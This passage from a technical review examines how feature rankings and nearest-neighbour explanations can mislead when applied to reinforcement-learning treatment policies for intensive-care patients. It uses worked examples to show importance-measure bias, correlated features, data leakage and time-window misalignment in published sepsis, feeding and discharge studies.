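The study describes the high rank of body weight as clinically expected, because guidelines set calories and protein by weight. But the forests predicted doses per kilogram. If clinicians gave everyone the same number of calories per kilogram, every patient would be at the same level and weight would not help predict it. Weight helps only when the dose per kilogram changes with weight, which can happen because clinicians ignore weight. For example, if they gave every patient 250 kcal in four hours, a 60-kilogram patient would get 4.2 kcal per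 kilogram, in the highest of the study's four levels, and a 100-kilogram patient would get 2.5, in the second lowest. Guidelines that recommend fewer calories per kilogram for very obese patients could also produce this pattern, and the ranking doesn't show which explanation is right.

Time since feeding began is also hard to interpret. Clinicians increase feeding in stages, but time may also be a proxy for earlier feeding amounts, which the forests did not have as inputs.

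### Do policies really use more information?

After the two top-ranked features, the feeding policy's decisions depended on urine output, creatinine, phosphate, sodium and the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure). The clinicians' decisions depended more narrowly on weight and time. Tan and colleagues conclude that their policy goes beyond "static weight-based heuristics".

Other groups report a similar contrast. Lejarza and colleagues found that their discharge policy used many more features than clinicians did, which they say helped it recognize patients at high risk of readmission or death. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, a 2023 study of patients waking from anaesthesia, used Shapley values instead of a forest's importance scores. Airway pressure ranked first for both the clinicians and the policy, but the policy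 also depended on spontaneous breathing and how long the patient had gone without breathing.

Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, counted how many features accounted for most of the importance in VentAI, a policy that chooses three ventilator settings. Eighty per cent of the total importance came from 19 features for the volume of each breath, 14 for the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths, and 18 for the oxygen concentration.

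A policy can have a long list of important features without being good medicine. The discharge policy has 400 clusters and, like the AI Clinician, decides by cluster. All the variables help determine the cluster, so the decision probably depends on many of them whether the policy is good or bad. Even a policy that assigned "keep" or "discharge" to each cluster at random would probably have a long list. Lejarza and colleagues compared their policy's costs with those of random policies, but they didn't compare the feature rankings.

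In the feeding study, the reward partly explains the feature ranking. Tan and colleagues rewarded their policy for keeping glucose, phosphate and sodium within target ranges, as well as for survival. It is reassuring that phosphate and sodium influence the policy's doses, but this is expected given the reward and isn't a new finding about nutrition.

Disagreement among doctors may also partly explain why the clinicians' list is shorter. If half of them respond to high creatinine by feeding more and half by feeding less, creatinine will hardly help a forest predict the dose, even though every doctor considered it. This explanation matters less for the discharge study, where the models predicted the clinicians' decisions almost as well as the policy's, but it remains possible for the feeding study.

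### Different goals, same top three

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) ranked features for five policies that differed only in their reward. Every ten minutes, each policy decides whether a patient should be on a ventilator and which of four dose levels of the sedative propofol to give. The reward has seven weighted parts, including one for stable vital signs and one for time spent on the ventilator.

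One policy weighted the parts equally, and three used random weights. For the fifth, Yu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain recorded decisions.

| Reward weights | Same combined decision as clinicians | Three most important features |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from clinicians | 53.9% | Age, heart rate, respiratory rate |
| Equal | 53.5% | Age, heart rate, respiratory rate |
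| Random, first set | 23.5% | Inspired oxygen, MAP, oxygen saturation |
| Random, second set | 14.1% | Inspired oxygen, MAP, end-expiratory pressure |
| Random, third set | 17.2% | Inspired oxygen, MAP, age |

(MAP could stand for mean airway pressure or mean arterial pressure; the inputs include both.)

The policies with equal and inferred reward weights have the same top three features, although their goals differ considerably. Equal weighting gives each part of the reward about 0.14. The inferred weights are 0.26 for stable vital signs, 0.28 for time on the ventilator, and as little as 0.02 for another part. Someone who saw only the rankings couldn't tell which policy had which goal. Random weights changed the ranking a lot, so a ranking made under one reward may not hold under another.

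The discharge study's published feature ranking warrants caution because it applies to only one setting of the penalty for an unsuccessful discharge. At that setting, the policy kept patients in intensive care an average of 2.4 days longer than clinicians did. With a somewhat lower penalty, it discharged them 0.88 days earlier than clinicians did.

Yu and colleagues also conclude that doctors pay more attention to physiological stability than to oxygenation. They inferred this from the policy that agreed with clinicians most, not from a ranking of features for the clinicians' own decisions. That policy chose the same sedative level as clinicians only 54.2 per cent of the time. It agreed with them on ventilation 99.7 per cent of the time, but the test data contain more than 1,000 ten-minute decisions per admission, so a rule that left the ventilator as it was, and was wrong twice per admission,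 would have done equally well.

Yu and colleagues describe no surrogate model, so the scores presumably come from the boosted trees that estimate the value of each action. If so, another difficulty is that a feature can rank high because it predicts how well patients do under any treatment. Their explanation for age's importance, that age is closely related to a patient's ability to recover, fits this reading. That relationship would help predict the outcome, but it isn't a reason to give one dose of propofol rather than another.

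### What the researchers checked

| Study | Data | Decision | Importance measure | Accuracy of the imitating model | Repeated fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 707 admissions | Ventilator on or off, and propofol level | Not named | No imitating model described | None described |
| Lejarza and colleagues | 51,675 intensive-care stays | Keep or discharge | Impurity | AUC 0.937 for the policy, 0.920 for clinicians | 50 |
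| Guo and colleagues | 13,762 admissions | Whether to give each of 500 drugs | Not named | None given | None described |
| Tan and colleagues | 11,378 patients | Levels of calories, protein and water | Permutation | None given | None described |

Only the discharge study reports enough to judge how well the imitating models worked and how much the scores vary, though its AUC does not measure fidelity. The coronary and feeding studies don't show how closely the forests imitated the policies, or whether the tenth feature on a list would still be there if the forest were refitted.

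None of the four studies defined a sensible ranking in advance. Guo et al. and Lejarza et al. reach almost the same conclusion, that the decisions rely on "sensible clinical features". But the coronary study's features came from guidelines, handbooks and papers on heart disease, so almost any ten of them would have looked sensible. In a stricter test, researchers would ask cardiologists which measurements they expect to matter for a particular drug and set how many of these must appear in the top ten, both before training a forest.

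Without such a test, almost any result can count in the policy's favour. Tan and colleagues treat the features that the policy shares with clinicians as evidence that it has a sound clinical basis, and the features it doesn't share as evidence that it is better attuned to physiology. Lejarza and colleagues argue similarly. Neither group says which ranking would have made them doubt their policy.

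The rankings make it plausible that these policies respond to recorded measurements that also predict what clinicians do, but they don't establish a common list of important features. Urine output, for instance, is among the top ten for both clinicians and the policy in the coronary study, but in the feeding study it is one of the features that distinguish the policy from clinicians. The difference could come from the illness, the decision, the importance measure or the inputs left out, and the published results can't separate these explanations. The four studies in the table also don't independently confirm one another, because all of them used records from the same Boston hospital, as did the AI Clinician's training. A habit of that hospital's doctors or a quirk of its record-keeping could therefore appear in every ranking.

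## When is a feature ranking misleading?

A feature ranking can mislead when the forest imitates the policy poorly, the scoring method favours some kinds of feature, or the table pairs a dose with measurements that staff took after giving it. Even a correct ranking misleads readers who take it as the reason for one patient's dose.

The AI Clinician's rankings drew public criticism within months. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) called the interpretability analysis "misleading at best" in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis?* Most of their critique concerns the estimated survival benefit and the data, but it also includes three objections to the rankings, all of which Komorowski and colleagues answered.

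### Three objections and the replies

Jeter and colleagues argued that the method shows only what distinguishes the AI Clinician from the clinicians, not why either would give a drug. Komorowski and colleagues agreed with this description but replied that the method was meant to find those differences.

Both the objection and the reply misdescribe the published analysis. According to the caption in the paper's supplement, which Jeter and colleagues quote, one forest predicted whether clinicians gave the drug and another predicted whether the AI Clinician would have given it. Showing what separates the two policies would have required a third forest, trained to predict where they disagree.

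Jeter and colleagues also claimed that, for a yes-or-no decision, the two plots "should be essentially identical", and that the visible differences came from the randomness of the forests. Komorowski and colleagues replied with a small table of the possible cases, in which both the clinicians and the policy give the drug, neither does, or only one does. They correctly argued that the forests should differ because the labels sometimes differ. We should expect identical plots only if the policy agrees with clinicians in every window, or in none.

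However, the reply doesn't establish that the differences in the plots were real. Even two forests trained on identical labels give slightly different scores, because each draws different bootstrap samples and feature subsets. An analyst can measure this variation by refitting the forests. Suppose lactate scores 0.09 in the policy's forest and 0.06 in the clinicians'. If the first score stays between 0.085 and 0.095 and the second between 0.055 and 0.065 over 50 refits of each forest, the forests' randomness can't explain the gap, but it could if both scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.11. Neither side reports such a test in its discussion of the plots.

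Refitting the forest accounts for only one source of chance. Drawing a new sample of patients before each refit would show whether the gap depends on which patients were in the data. Rebuilding the policy as well, as Lejarza and colleagues did, would show whether the gap depends on one run of the learning method, which is a real possibility for the AI Clinician.

Komorowski and colleagues conceded the remaining objection, that the ranking does not explain individual doses. The ranking is an average over all windows, and a chart in the critique shows how much that can hide. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the method on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and plotted one patient's course. Between about hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 for much of the time, yet their version of the policy recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected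 that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one hand-picked case proves little. They added that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. These are fair points about the AI Clinician, but the ranking would look the same whether or not blood pressure had influenced the recommendation in those fifteen hours.

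### Policy-X

To support their first objection, Jeter and colleagues imagined a "policy-X" that follows the clinicians when a patient's comorbidity index, a score for other illnesses, is low or moderate, and withdraws treatment when it is high. They expected the method to reveal only the factors behind the index, and nothing about how patients with lower scores are treated. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the example "explains very well why this method is appropriate", because they wanted to know which parameters lead to a decision.

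Some invented numbers help to decide between them. Out of 1,000 windows, 300 have a mean arterial pressure below 65, and clinicians give a vasopressor in exactly those. One fifth of the windows, at every level of pressure, belong to patients with a high comorbidity index. Policy-X therefore treats 240 of the 300 windows and leaves 60 untreated. If both features are yes-or-no columns, a single tree that always takes the best split gives these impurity importances:

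| What the tree predicts | Low blood pressure | High comorbidity |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' treatment | 0.420 | 0 |
| Policy-X's treatment | 0.269 | 0.096 |
| Whether the two disagree | 0.084 | 0.029 |

The first two rows correspond to the analysis that Komorowski and colleagues published. Blood pressure ranks first in both, and comorbidity appears only for policy-X. An analyst would learn that policy-X depends on a patient's other illnesses and that the clinicians' decisions don't. This is useful, and more than Jeter and colleagues acknowledged.

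But the second row doesn't show that policy-X abandons the patients with the most illnesses. Doctors consider other illnesses when they treat sepsis, so comorbidity would look reasonable in second place. Policy-X would therefore pass a test of whether a policy relies on sensible clinical features.

In the third row, blood pressure scores almost three times as high as comorbidity, even though comorbidity defines the difference between the two policies. This happens because the policies can disagree only over patients whom clinicians treat, so the tree needs both features to find the 60 windows, and the impurity falls most at the second split. A software setting can reverse the order. In a forest that picks one candidate feature at random for each split, as in one of Breiman's versions, the averages are 0.062 for comorbidity and 0.050 for blood pressure. An analyst who looked through the 60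 windows would see at once what they have in common.

### Importance has no direction

An importance score doesn't show whether a higher value of the feature makes treatment more or less likely. If blood pressure is below 65 in four windows and 65 or above in six, one policy might give a vasopressor only in the four low-pressure windows and another only in the other six. Blood pressure can have the same importance score for both policies, even though doctors would universally regard vasopressors for patients with normal pressure as harmful, as Jeter and colleagues point out.

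For both policies, a split at 65 separates the labels perfectly and lowers the impurity from 0.48 to 0. Exchanging "treat" and "don't treat" turns the treated share $p$ into $1-p$, and the Gini impurity stays the same:

$$1-p^2-(1-p)^2=1-(1-p)^2-p^2$$

Permutation importance also gives blood pressure the same score for both policies, 0.48, because each tree is right in all ten windows before the shuffle and in 52 per cent of them on average afterwards. If the table had 47 more features, their scores would also match, and the two rankings would be identical apart from chance variation between forests.

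Two real policies may well respond to one measurement in opposite ways, though they are rarely exact opposites overall. If one policy gives more fluid when lactate is high and the other gives less, lactate can rank near the top for both.

For each highly ranked feature, the analyst can plot how often the policy recommends the drug at each value, next to the same curve for clinicians. Without this plot, readers have to guess whether the policy recommends the drug more or less often as the feature increases, and they will probably assume the direction that makes medical sense.

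### High fidelity can hide the important cases

Low fidelity is a good reason to disregard a ranking, but a ranking with high fidelity can also be badly misleading if the remaining errors are important, as with policy-X.

Suppose the only rule in the surrogate for policy-X is to treat when blood pressure is below 65. The surrogate agrees with policy-X in 940 of the 1,000 windows, a fidelity of 94 per cent. Comorbidity has an importance of zero because the surrogate doesn't use it. The 60 errors are exactly the windows in which policy-X leaves a patient with low pressure untreated. Someone who saw the fidelity and the ranking would conclude that policy-X treats low blood pressure, as doctors do.

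Analysts can guard against this by reporting fidelity separately for treated windows, untreated windows, and windows where the policy differs from what clinicians did. Here, fidelity in the last group would be 0 out of 60.

Policies that decide by cluster, like the AI Clinician's, are hard to copy with a decision tree. Each split uses one feature, but the border between two clusters usually depends on all the variables, so a tree must approximate it in many small steps. There may be too few windows near the borders to make those steps fine enough. Results from Lejarza and colleagues, whose discharge policy also decides by cluster, suggest that the problem is manageable for yes-or-no decisions.

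### Features with many possible splits

Impurity importance can be biased even with perfect fidelity. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) showed in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* that forests' importance scores are unreliable when features differ in their scale of measurement or number of categories. Hospital data routinely mix such features. For example, ventilator status offers one possible split, while weight offers hundreds.

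An example with just four windows can show how the bias arises. Clinicians treated two of the windows, and their decision was unrelated to either of two features. One feature is yes for two windows and no for the other two. The other has a different value in each window, so it has three possible thresholds. The two treatments can fall on the four windows in six equally likely ways.

| | Yes-or-no feature | Feature with four values |
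|---|---|---|
| Possible splits | 1 | 3 |
| Impurity decrease in two of the six cases | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best decrease in the other four cases | 0 | 0.167 |
| Average decrease | 0.167 | 0.278 |

If two features are useless, the one with more possible split thresholds has more chances to fit the labels by luck, and the algorithm keeps the threshold that fits best. In a fully grown forest, this happens at thousands of small splits near the bottom of the trees.

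The bias toward features with many categories also affects some other importance measures. *Exploitation of surrogate variables in random forests for unbiased analysis* (2023) tested three measures on simulated data in which no feature was related to the outcome. One measure rated features with many categories as more important. The other two, which are versions of impurity importance corrected for the bias, did not. However, their scores varied more for features with many categories, so those features were still more likely to score high by chance.

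Permutation importance on held-out patients avoids most of the problem, because a lucky split doesn't help predict decisions for new patients. The analyst can also add columns of random values to the table before training and distrust any feature that scores no higher than they do. The table needs a random column of each type, because a random yes-or-no column would score too low to be a fair comparison for a continuous feature such as body weight.

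Lejarza and colleagues used impurity importance, so the order of features within each of their lists may partly reflect this bias. Their comparison between the policy and the clinicians is less vulnerable to it, because both models had the same input features.

### Correlated features

When several features carry nearly the same information, their importance is divided among them. The AI Clinician's inputs, for example, include both mean and systolic blood pressure, which rise and fall together. Suppose mean pressure has an importance of 0.30 in a forest and lactate has 0.20. The analyst then adds systolic and diastolic pressure, and each of the three pressures is used in about a third of the splits that previously used mean pressure. Each now has an importance of about 0.10, so lactate ranks first, even though the decisions have not changed.

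Permutation importance can fall even further. When the analyst shuffles only mean pressure, the trees that use the other two pressure columns still predict well and may outvote the trees that rely on mean pressure. All three columns could then score close to zero even though the forest depends heavily on blood pressure.

Correlation between features can also raise a feature's score. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, traced this bias to two mechanisms. One is that trees tend to select correlated features. If a policy depends only on mean pressure, and mean pressure isn't among the candidates at some split, systolic pressure can take its place and receive a score for information the two share. The other is that shuffling systolic pressure breaks its link with mean pressure as well as its link with the decision, and the accuracy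 lost from either break counts as importance.

In a conditional shuffle, the analyst scores systolic pressure by shuffling it only among windows with similar mean pressure. If accuracy hardly changes, systolic pressure adds little to what mean pressure already provides.

An ordinary shuffle also produces impossible patients, such as one with a mean pressure of 90 and a systolic pressure of 70, because the mean can never exceed the systolic value. The forest had no such windows in training, so its errors on them depend on how it extrapolates. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) makes this point and adds that measuring importance requires fitting at least one more model. That model might be a forest trained without the feature. But if the analyst removes only mean pressure, systolic pressure will largely replace it, and vice versa, so both would appear unimportant.

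It is usually better to decide in advance which columns belong together, shuffle or remove them as a group, and report one score for "blood pressure". A doctor is unlikely to care which of the three blood pressure columns the forest used most. Grouping also makes the ranking more stable. Closely correlated columns can serve for the same splits, so changing a few patients or the random seed may reverse their order, and a feature near the bottom of a top ten can drop out of it without any change in the policy.

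### Two measures can agree and both mislead

Agreement between impurity and permutation importance does not necessarily confirm a feature ranking, even though the two measures have different weaknesses. Chawla, Garg and Singh (2026) treat it as confirmation in *Enhancing Personalized Bladder Cancer Treatment Through Reinforcement Learning*. Their data cover 118 people with recurring bladder tumours who received a placebo, pyridoxine (vitamin B6) or thiotepa, a chemotherapy drug. Random forests predict how the size and number of a patient's tumours will change after each treatment, and a policy then learns by treating simulated patients whose tumours follow these predictions.

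Chawla and colleagues compared the two importance scores for each feature and found small differences. They concluded that the model "is learning true relationships rather than overfitting to noise", isn't biased towards any feature, and makes transparent decisions.

These scores don't concern the policy's decisions, because the forests predict tumours, not treatments. The conclusion doesn't follow even for the forests. Both measures use the same fitted model, so their agreement shows at most that they identify the same columns as useful to it. The two opposite blood-pressure policies each scored 0.48 on both measures, so the scores don't distinguish them.

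The most important feature that Chawla and colleagues identify is "recur", which they describe as the total number of recurrences per patient. Nobody can know this total until follow-up ends, so a forest that uses it to predict what happens after an early treatment is using information from the patient's future. This would help the forest a great deal, and both measures would therefore rank the feature highly. Chawla and colleagues note that recurrence information is already "embedded in the features", but they present this as a harmless explanation for the high accuracy.

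The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The difference for "recur" (0.005432) is described as the highest, but those listed for the number of tumours (0.008312) and tumour size (0.007891) are larger.

They also ran a more informative test, training a forest on shuffled outcomes. Its importance scores were drastically lower and it predicted poorly, so the original forest was unlikely to be fitting pure noise. The test doesn't rule out that the original forest relied on leaked information, because shuffling the outcomes also breaks their link to any leaked information.

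Comparing impurity importance with permutation importance is most useful when the two disagree. A feature with high impurity importance but almost no permutation importance on held-out patients has probably helped the forest memorize its training data. This check works only if all of a patient's rows are in either the training set or the held-out set. In the bladder data, the initial number and size of the tumours and the total number of recurrences are the same in all of a patient's rows, so a forest could easily recognize patients it had seen in training. Chawla and colleagues describe their split only as a proportion of the data, so some patients may have had rows in both sets.

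### When a drug's effect looks like its cause

Information from the future can enter sepsis data less visibly, when the data are divided into time windows. *Off by a beat*, a 2026 paper in npj Digital Medicine by Shengpu Tang and three co-authors, describes how this happens. According to an account of the study from Emory University, where Tang works, the state summarizes a whole window and is complete only when the window ends, but the doctors chose the treatment earlier, at the start of the window or partway through. Researchers who pair the summary with the treatment from the same window are therefore treating measurements taken after a decision as grounds for it.

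Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 at eight o'clock. A doctor starts a vasopressor, and the next three hourly readings are 72, 78 and 80. The average for the window is 70, so the table shows a patient with acceptable blood pressure who received a vasopressor. The drug raised the pressure, but the table makes it look as if the pressure was already acceptable when the doctor gave the drug.

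This can badly distort a ranking. Suppose again that there are ten windows, four of which begin with a blood pressure below 65, and that clinicians treat exactly those four. A split at 65 has an importance of 0.48 if it uses the pressures measured before treatment. If it uses the window averages instead, and the drug lifts the average above 65 in three of the treated windows, only one treated window remains below the threshold. The other three are grouped with the six untreated windows, and the importance of the split falls to 0.08, even though the clinicians decided entirely by blood pressure.

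Other features can rise in the ranking for the same reason. Large volumes of intravenous fluid dilute the blood, which lowers its haemoglobin concentration. In a misaligned table, low haemoglobin would help predict who received a lot of fluid, and a reader might conclude that doctors gave the fluid because haemoglobin was low.

According to Emory University, Tang and colleagues examined studies that used reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment and found the error in 80 per cent of them, including Tang's own earlier work. They used simulations based on clinical data to compare policies trained with and without the error. The misaligned policies recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and left simulated mortality unchanged, while correctly aligned policies lowered it by 8 to 10 per cent. That reduction depends on how closely the simulated patients'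 responses match those of real patients, so it isn't an estimate of lives saved in a hospital. The 80 per cent figure doesn't depend on a simulation and is more troubling for readers of published rankings.

The error is hard to notice because the policy performs well on test data that have the same misalignment. A surrogate's fidelity doesn't reveal the problem either, because the surrogate and the policy use the same table. The ranking for a misaligned policy may be quite accurate, since the policy does respond to measurements taken after the dose. It becomes misleading when someone takes it as evidence that the policy will make sensible decisions at the bedside, where those measurements don't exist yet.

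Shifting the treatments by one step corrects this. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) paired the measurements from each window with the treatment in the next one. An analyst ranking features can do the same for both forests. If blood pressure then ranks higher and haemoglobin lower, the original ranking probably reflected the treatments' effects rather than their causes.

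### Are four-hour windows too long?

Jeter and colleagues had described much the same problem seven years earlier, when they objected to the AI Clinician's four-hour windows. Within one window, a patient's blood pressure can fall sharply, doctors can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. They warned that the policy could learn from such records to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. They accepted long windows for measurements that change slowly, such as white cell count, but not for heart rate, blood pressure or urine output.

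Komorowski and colleagues agreed that a four-hour window is "quite coarse" but defended it as an initial compromise between data availability and the ability to capture sudden changes. Shorter windows more often contain no new laboratory results, so researchers must fill in more values.

Shifting the treatments puts causes and effects in the right order, but when windows are long, it can pair a reading with a much later dose. With four-hour windows, a reading from just after 8 a.m. may be paired with a dose from just before 4 p.m. If blood pressure falls at 12:30 p.m. and the doctor responds fifteen minutes later, the features don't include the fall, because they come from the window that ended at noon. Blood pressure would again seem less important than it was.

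Four-hour windows have nevertheless remained the convention. Sun and Tang list thirteen sepsis studies and record eleven as using four-hour windows, at least in part. (One of the eleven is the critique by Jeter and colleagues, although they describe using one-hour windows in their reconstruction.) In another of the eleven, published in 2021, Lu and colleagues found that changing to one-hour windows significantly altered the learned policy.

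To isolate the effect of window length, Sun and Tang trained policies with windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients from the Boston database, adjusting the fluid levels to the length of the window. The learning method restricts the policy to treatments clinicians might plausibly give, so they also compared two ways of estimating those treatments. One estimate came from similar patient states and stayed fixed during training, and the other came from a neural network. The results depended on the estimate used, but policies with one-hour and two-hour windows and the fixed estimate had the best and most stable performance overall. These results are estimates from past records, so they support shorter windows but don't prove that patients would do better. They also don't show directly how a feature ranking would change.

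Jeter and colleagues call the response to a vasopressor nearly instantaneous, so even a one-hour window is long by comparison. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), a simulated trial, recommends keeping the natural intervals between decisions rather than using fixed windows of any length. It concludes that policies trained on a regular schedule adapt poorly to decisions made at irregular times, and that the usual tests on past records can't detect this if they use the same schedule.

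A feature ranking can mislead when measurements are averaged over a time window, because the average may include values recorded after the dose was chosen. To avoid this, the analyst could take each time at which a doctor started, changed or reviewed a drug, and use only the last measurements available before it. Decisions to leave a dose alone would be difficult to date, because hospital databases log them less reliably than changes of dose.

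## How can similar past patients explain a recommended dose?

A clinician can judge how unusual a recommended dose is by looking at what doctors gave to the most similar patients in the records. This is a local explanation, unlike a feature ranking. The comparison depends heavily on how similarity is defined, and the past patients shown may not have influenced the recommendation.

An analyst chooses which features to compare and a distance, a formula that combines the differences between two patient windows into one number. The software computes the distance from the current window to every past window, then shows the doses that clinicians gave in the closest windows, called the nearest neighbours, beside the recommended dose. It should skip the patient's own earlier windows and take at most one window from each past patient. Otherwise, ten "similar patients" may be only three people at different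 hours of their stay.

### Three past patients, two answers

Take an invented patient with a mean arterial pressure of 58 and a lactate of 4.0. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.) The two measurements have different units, so the analyst divides each difference by a scale, here 10 for pressure and 2 for lactate:

$$d=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{difference in pressure}}{10}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\text{difference in lactate}}{2}\right)^2}$$

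The records contain three past patients:

| Past patient | Pressure | Lactate | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) | Distance | Distance if lactate differences count four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 4.2 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| B | 55 | 3.0 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 2.02 |
| C | 70 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The two nearest patients are A and B, with a mean dose of 0.125, so a policy recommendation of 0.13 would look like ordinary practice. But if the analyst multiplies the lactate differences by four, the two nearest are A and C, with a mean dose of 0.06, and the same recommendation looks like more than twice the usual dose.

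We can't tell from the three doses which distance is better. A doctor might object that patient C needed a vasopressor less, regardless of lactate, because their blood pressure was already above the usual target of 65. The doctor can raise this objection only if the display shows the neighbours' measurements as well as their doses.

The way the formula combines the differences can also change which patients are chosen. Suppose lactate differences count only twice as much. With the formula above, B is still nearer than C, at 1.04 against 1.20. If the analyst adds the scaled differences without squaring them (the Manhattan distance), B is at 1.30 and C at 1.20, so C replaces B. *Instance-based concept learning from multiclass DNA microarray data* compares these two distances and two others on gene data, which have far more features than most hospital tables.

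### Did the policy use these patients?

You can test whether the neighbours contributed to a recommendation by deleting them from the records and recomputing the dose. The dose may change if the policy calculates it from the neighbours, but it can't change if the software only looked them up afterwards as an illustration.

Looking up similar cases after a model makes its prediction is an old idea in medical computing. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) proposed it in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* for models such as neural networks and decision trees, which make predictions without consulting individual past cases. They used the trained model to measure which training cases were most similar to the new one. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) also retrieved past cases in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, to support the predictions of models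 that users couldn't inspect. In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham and Nugent (2009) wrote that supplying just the nearest case had proved inadequate. They argued for choosing cases by how useful they are as explanations, and warned that users may not see why a case is relevant.

Other models base their predictions directly on past cases. In *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018), a neural network places all the training cases in a low-dimensional space and predicts by averaging their labels, giving more weight to cases closer to the new one. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) describes the explanations from a related design as "loyal to what the network actually computes". It contrasts them with explanations made afterwards, which can change with the model chosen to produce them.

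When a prediction is an average of past cases, an analyst can give each case a weight and check that the weighted sum equals the prediction. For patients A and B, the weights are one half each, and 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125. *Obtaining Example-based Explanations From Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2025) extends this kind of weighting to deep networks. The method wouldn't suit the AI Clinician, which picks the treatment with the highest expected value instead of averaging the doses clinicians gave.

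Recent systems often fall between the two designs, because they pass the retrieved patients to a language model that writes the recommendation. *PACE-RAG* (2026) recommends drugs this way, but not doses. The retrieved patients can influence what the model recommends, but a reader can't tell how much. According to *MED-COPILOT* (2026), clinical systems that give language models retrieved evidence still make little use of similar patients.

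### A policy made from 300 neighbours

For sepsis, the clearest example of a policy that uses neighbours comes from Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used records of 15,415 adults from the Boston database, again in four-hour windows and with 25 possible treatments. A neural network compressed each patient's history up to the present window into 128 numbers. To recommend a treatment, their "kernel policy" finds the 300 training windows with the most similar numbers, drops those of patients who died, and recommends each treatment $a$ in proportion to how often the survivors received it:

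$$\pi_k(a\mid s)=\frac{\text{surviving neighbours who received }a}{\text{all surviving neighbours}}$$

Here the neighbours are the whole reason for the recommendation, and anyone with access to the records can recount them.

But counting only survivors can bias the policy against treatments given to sicker patients. Suppose that 100 of the 300 neighbours were sicker and received a vasopressor, and 60 of them survived. The other 200 received none, and 180 survived. Clinicians gave the drug to a third of the neighbours, but only a quarter of the survivors received it. The kernel policy would therefore recommend the drug less often than clinicians gave it, even if the drug had saved some of the 60. This may have happened in practice, since the kernel policy recommended no treatment about twice as often as clinicians chose it and very rarely recommended vasopressors. Peng and colleagues suspect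 that the surviving neighbours were healthier to begin with.

They combined this policy with a second one, based on a deep neural network that estimates the value of every treatment. Such a network can assign high values to treatments that clinicians almost never gave, so they barred the second policy from recommending any treatment that fewer than 1 per cent of the 300 neighbours had received. For this deep policy, the neighbours only rule treatments out. Telling a clinician that four of the 300 neighbours received the recommended treatment explains why it was permitted, but not why the policy chose it over the other permitted treatments.

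The final policy is a weighted average of the two:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=p_k\,\pi_k(a\mid s)+(1-p_k)\,\pi_d(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi_d$ is the deep policy and $p_k$ is the weight on the kernel policy. If $p_k$ is 0.8, and the two policies give a treatment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, its final probability is 0.42. The weight depends on nine features of the case, including age, measures of illness severity and the distance to the farthest of the neighbours. That distance is useful because every patient has 300 nearest neighbours, but an unusual patient may have none who are really similar.

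In the test data, the final policy agreed with the kernel policy in 87 per cent of windows, so the surviving neighbours would usually be a reasonable explanation of its recommendation. In 4.4 per cent, it chose a treatment that neither the kernel policy nor the deep policy ranked first. This can happen when they rank different treatments first but the same treatment second.

Peng and colleagues also tested a version of the kernel policy that judged similarity by the current window alone, without the patient's history. Its estimated value was 3.73, slightly below the clinicians' 3.76, compared with 4.46 when the history was included. These are estimates from past records, in units of a reward based on predicted risk of death, but they show how much a policy of this kind depends on how similarity is defined.

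### How many neighbours?

In the three-patient example with the original distance, the mean dose is 0.10 for one neighbour, 0.125 for two and 0.09 for three. One odd case can change the result when there are few neighbours, but a longer list starts to include patients who aren't very similar.

The best number of neighbours also depends on how they will be used. Peng and colleagues tried between 200 and 500 and chose 300 because it gave the best estimated performance, but that is too many records for a doctor to read at the bedside. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, which shows how similar people's memory and thinking changed over six years, uses ten, chosen by rule of thumb. Ten is easy to look through but too few to estimate how common a treatment is. If clinicians gave a treatment to 20 per cent of such patients overall, the share would have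 a standard error of about 13 percentage points among ten neighbours and about 2 among 300. An analyst could calculate the share from a large group and show the doctor a few of its closest members.

A fixed number has the further problem that the software always finds that many neighbours, however distant. The alternative is a threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, studied the treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care and turned distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

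$$\text{similarity}=e^{-d^2}$$

They counted only windows with a similarity of at least 0.95. By this standard, patient A just qualifies as a neighbour, at 0.951, while B (0.71) and C (0.24) don't. If lactate differences count four times as much, A's similarity falls to 0.82 and nobody qualifies. An empty list is still useful because it shows the doctor that the records contain no close match. PACE-RAG sets both a minimum similarity of 0.9 and a maximum of seven records per search.

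Averaging the neighbours' doses can also mislead. Many septic patients receive no vasopressor, so four neighbours might have received 0, 0, 0 and 0.40. The mean is 0.10, which none of them received. Listing the four doses avoids this problem and takes hardly more space.

### Too many features in the distance

A doctor can see why two patients are close when they are compared on two features, but with 48, as in the AI Clinician, unimportant differences can obscure important ones.

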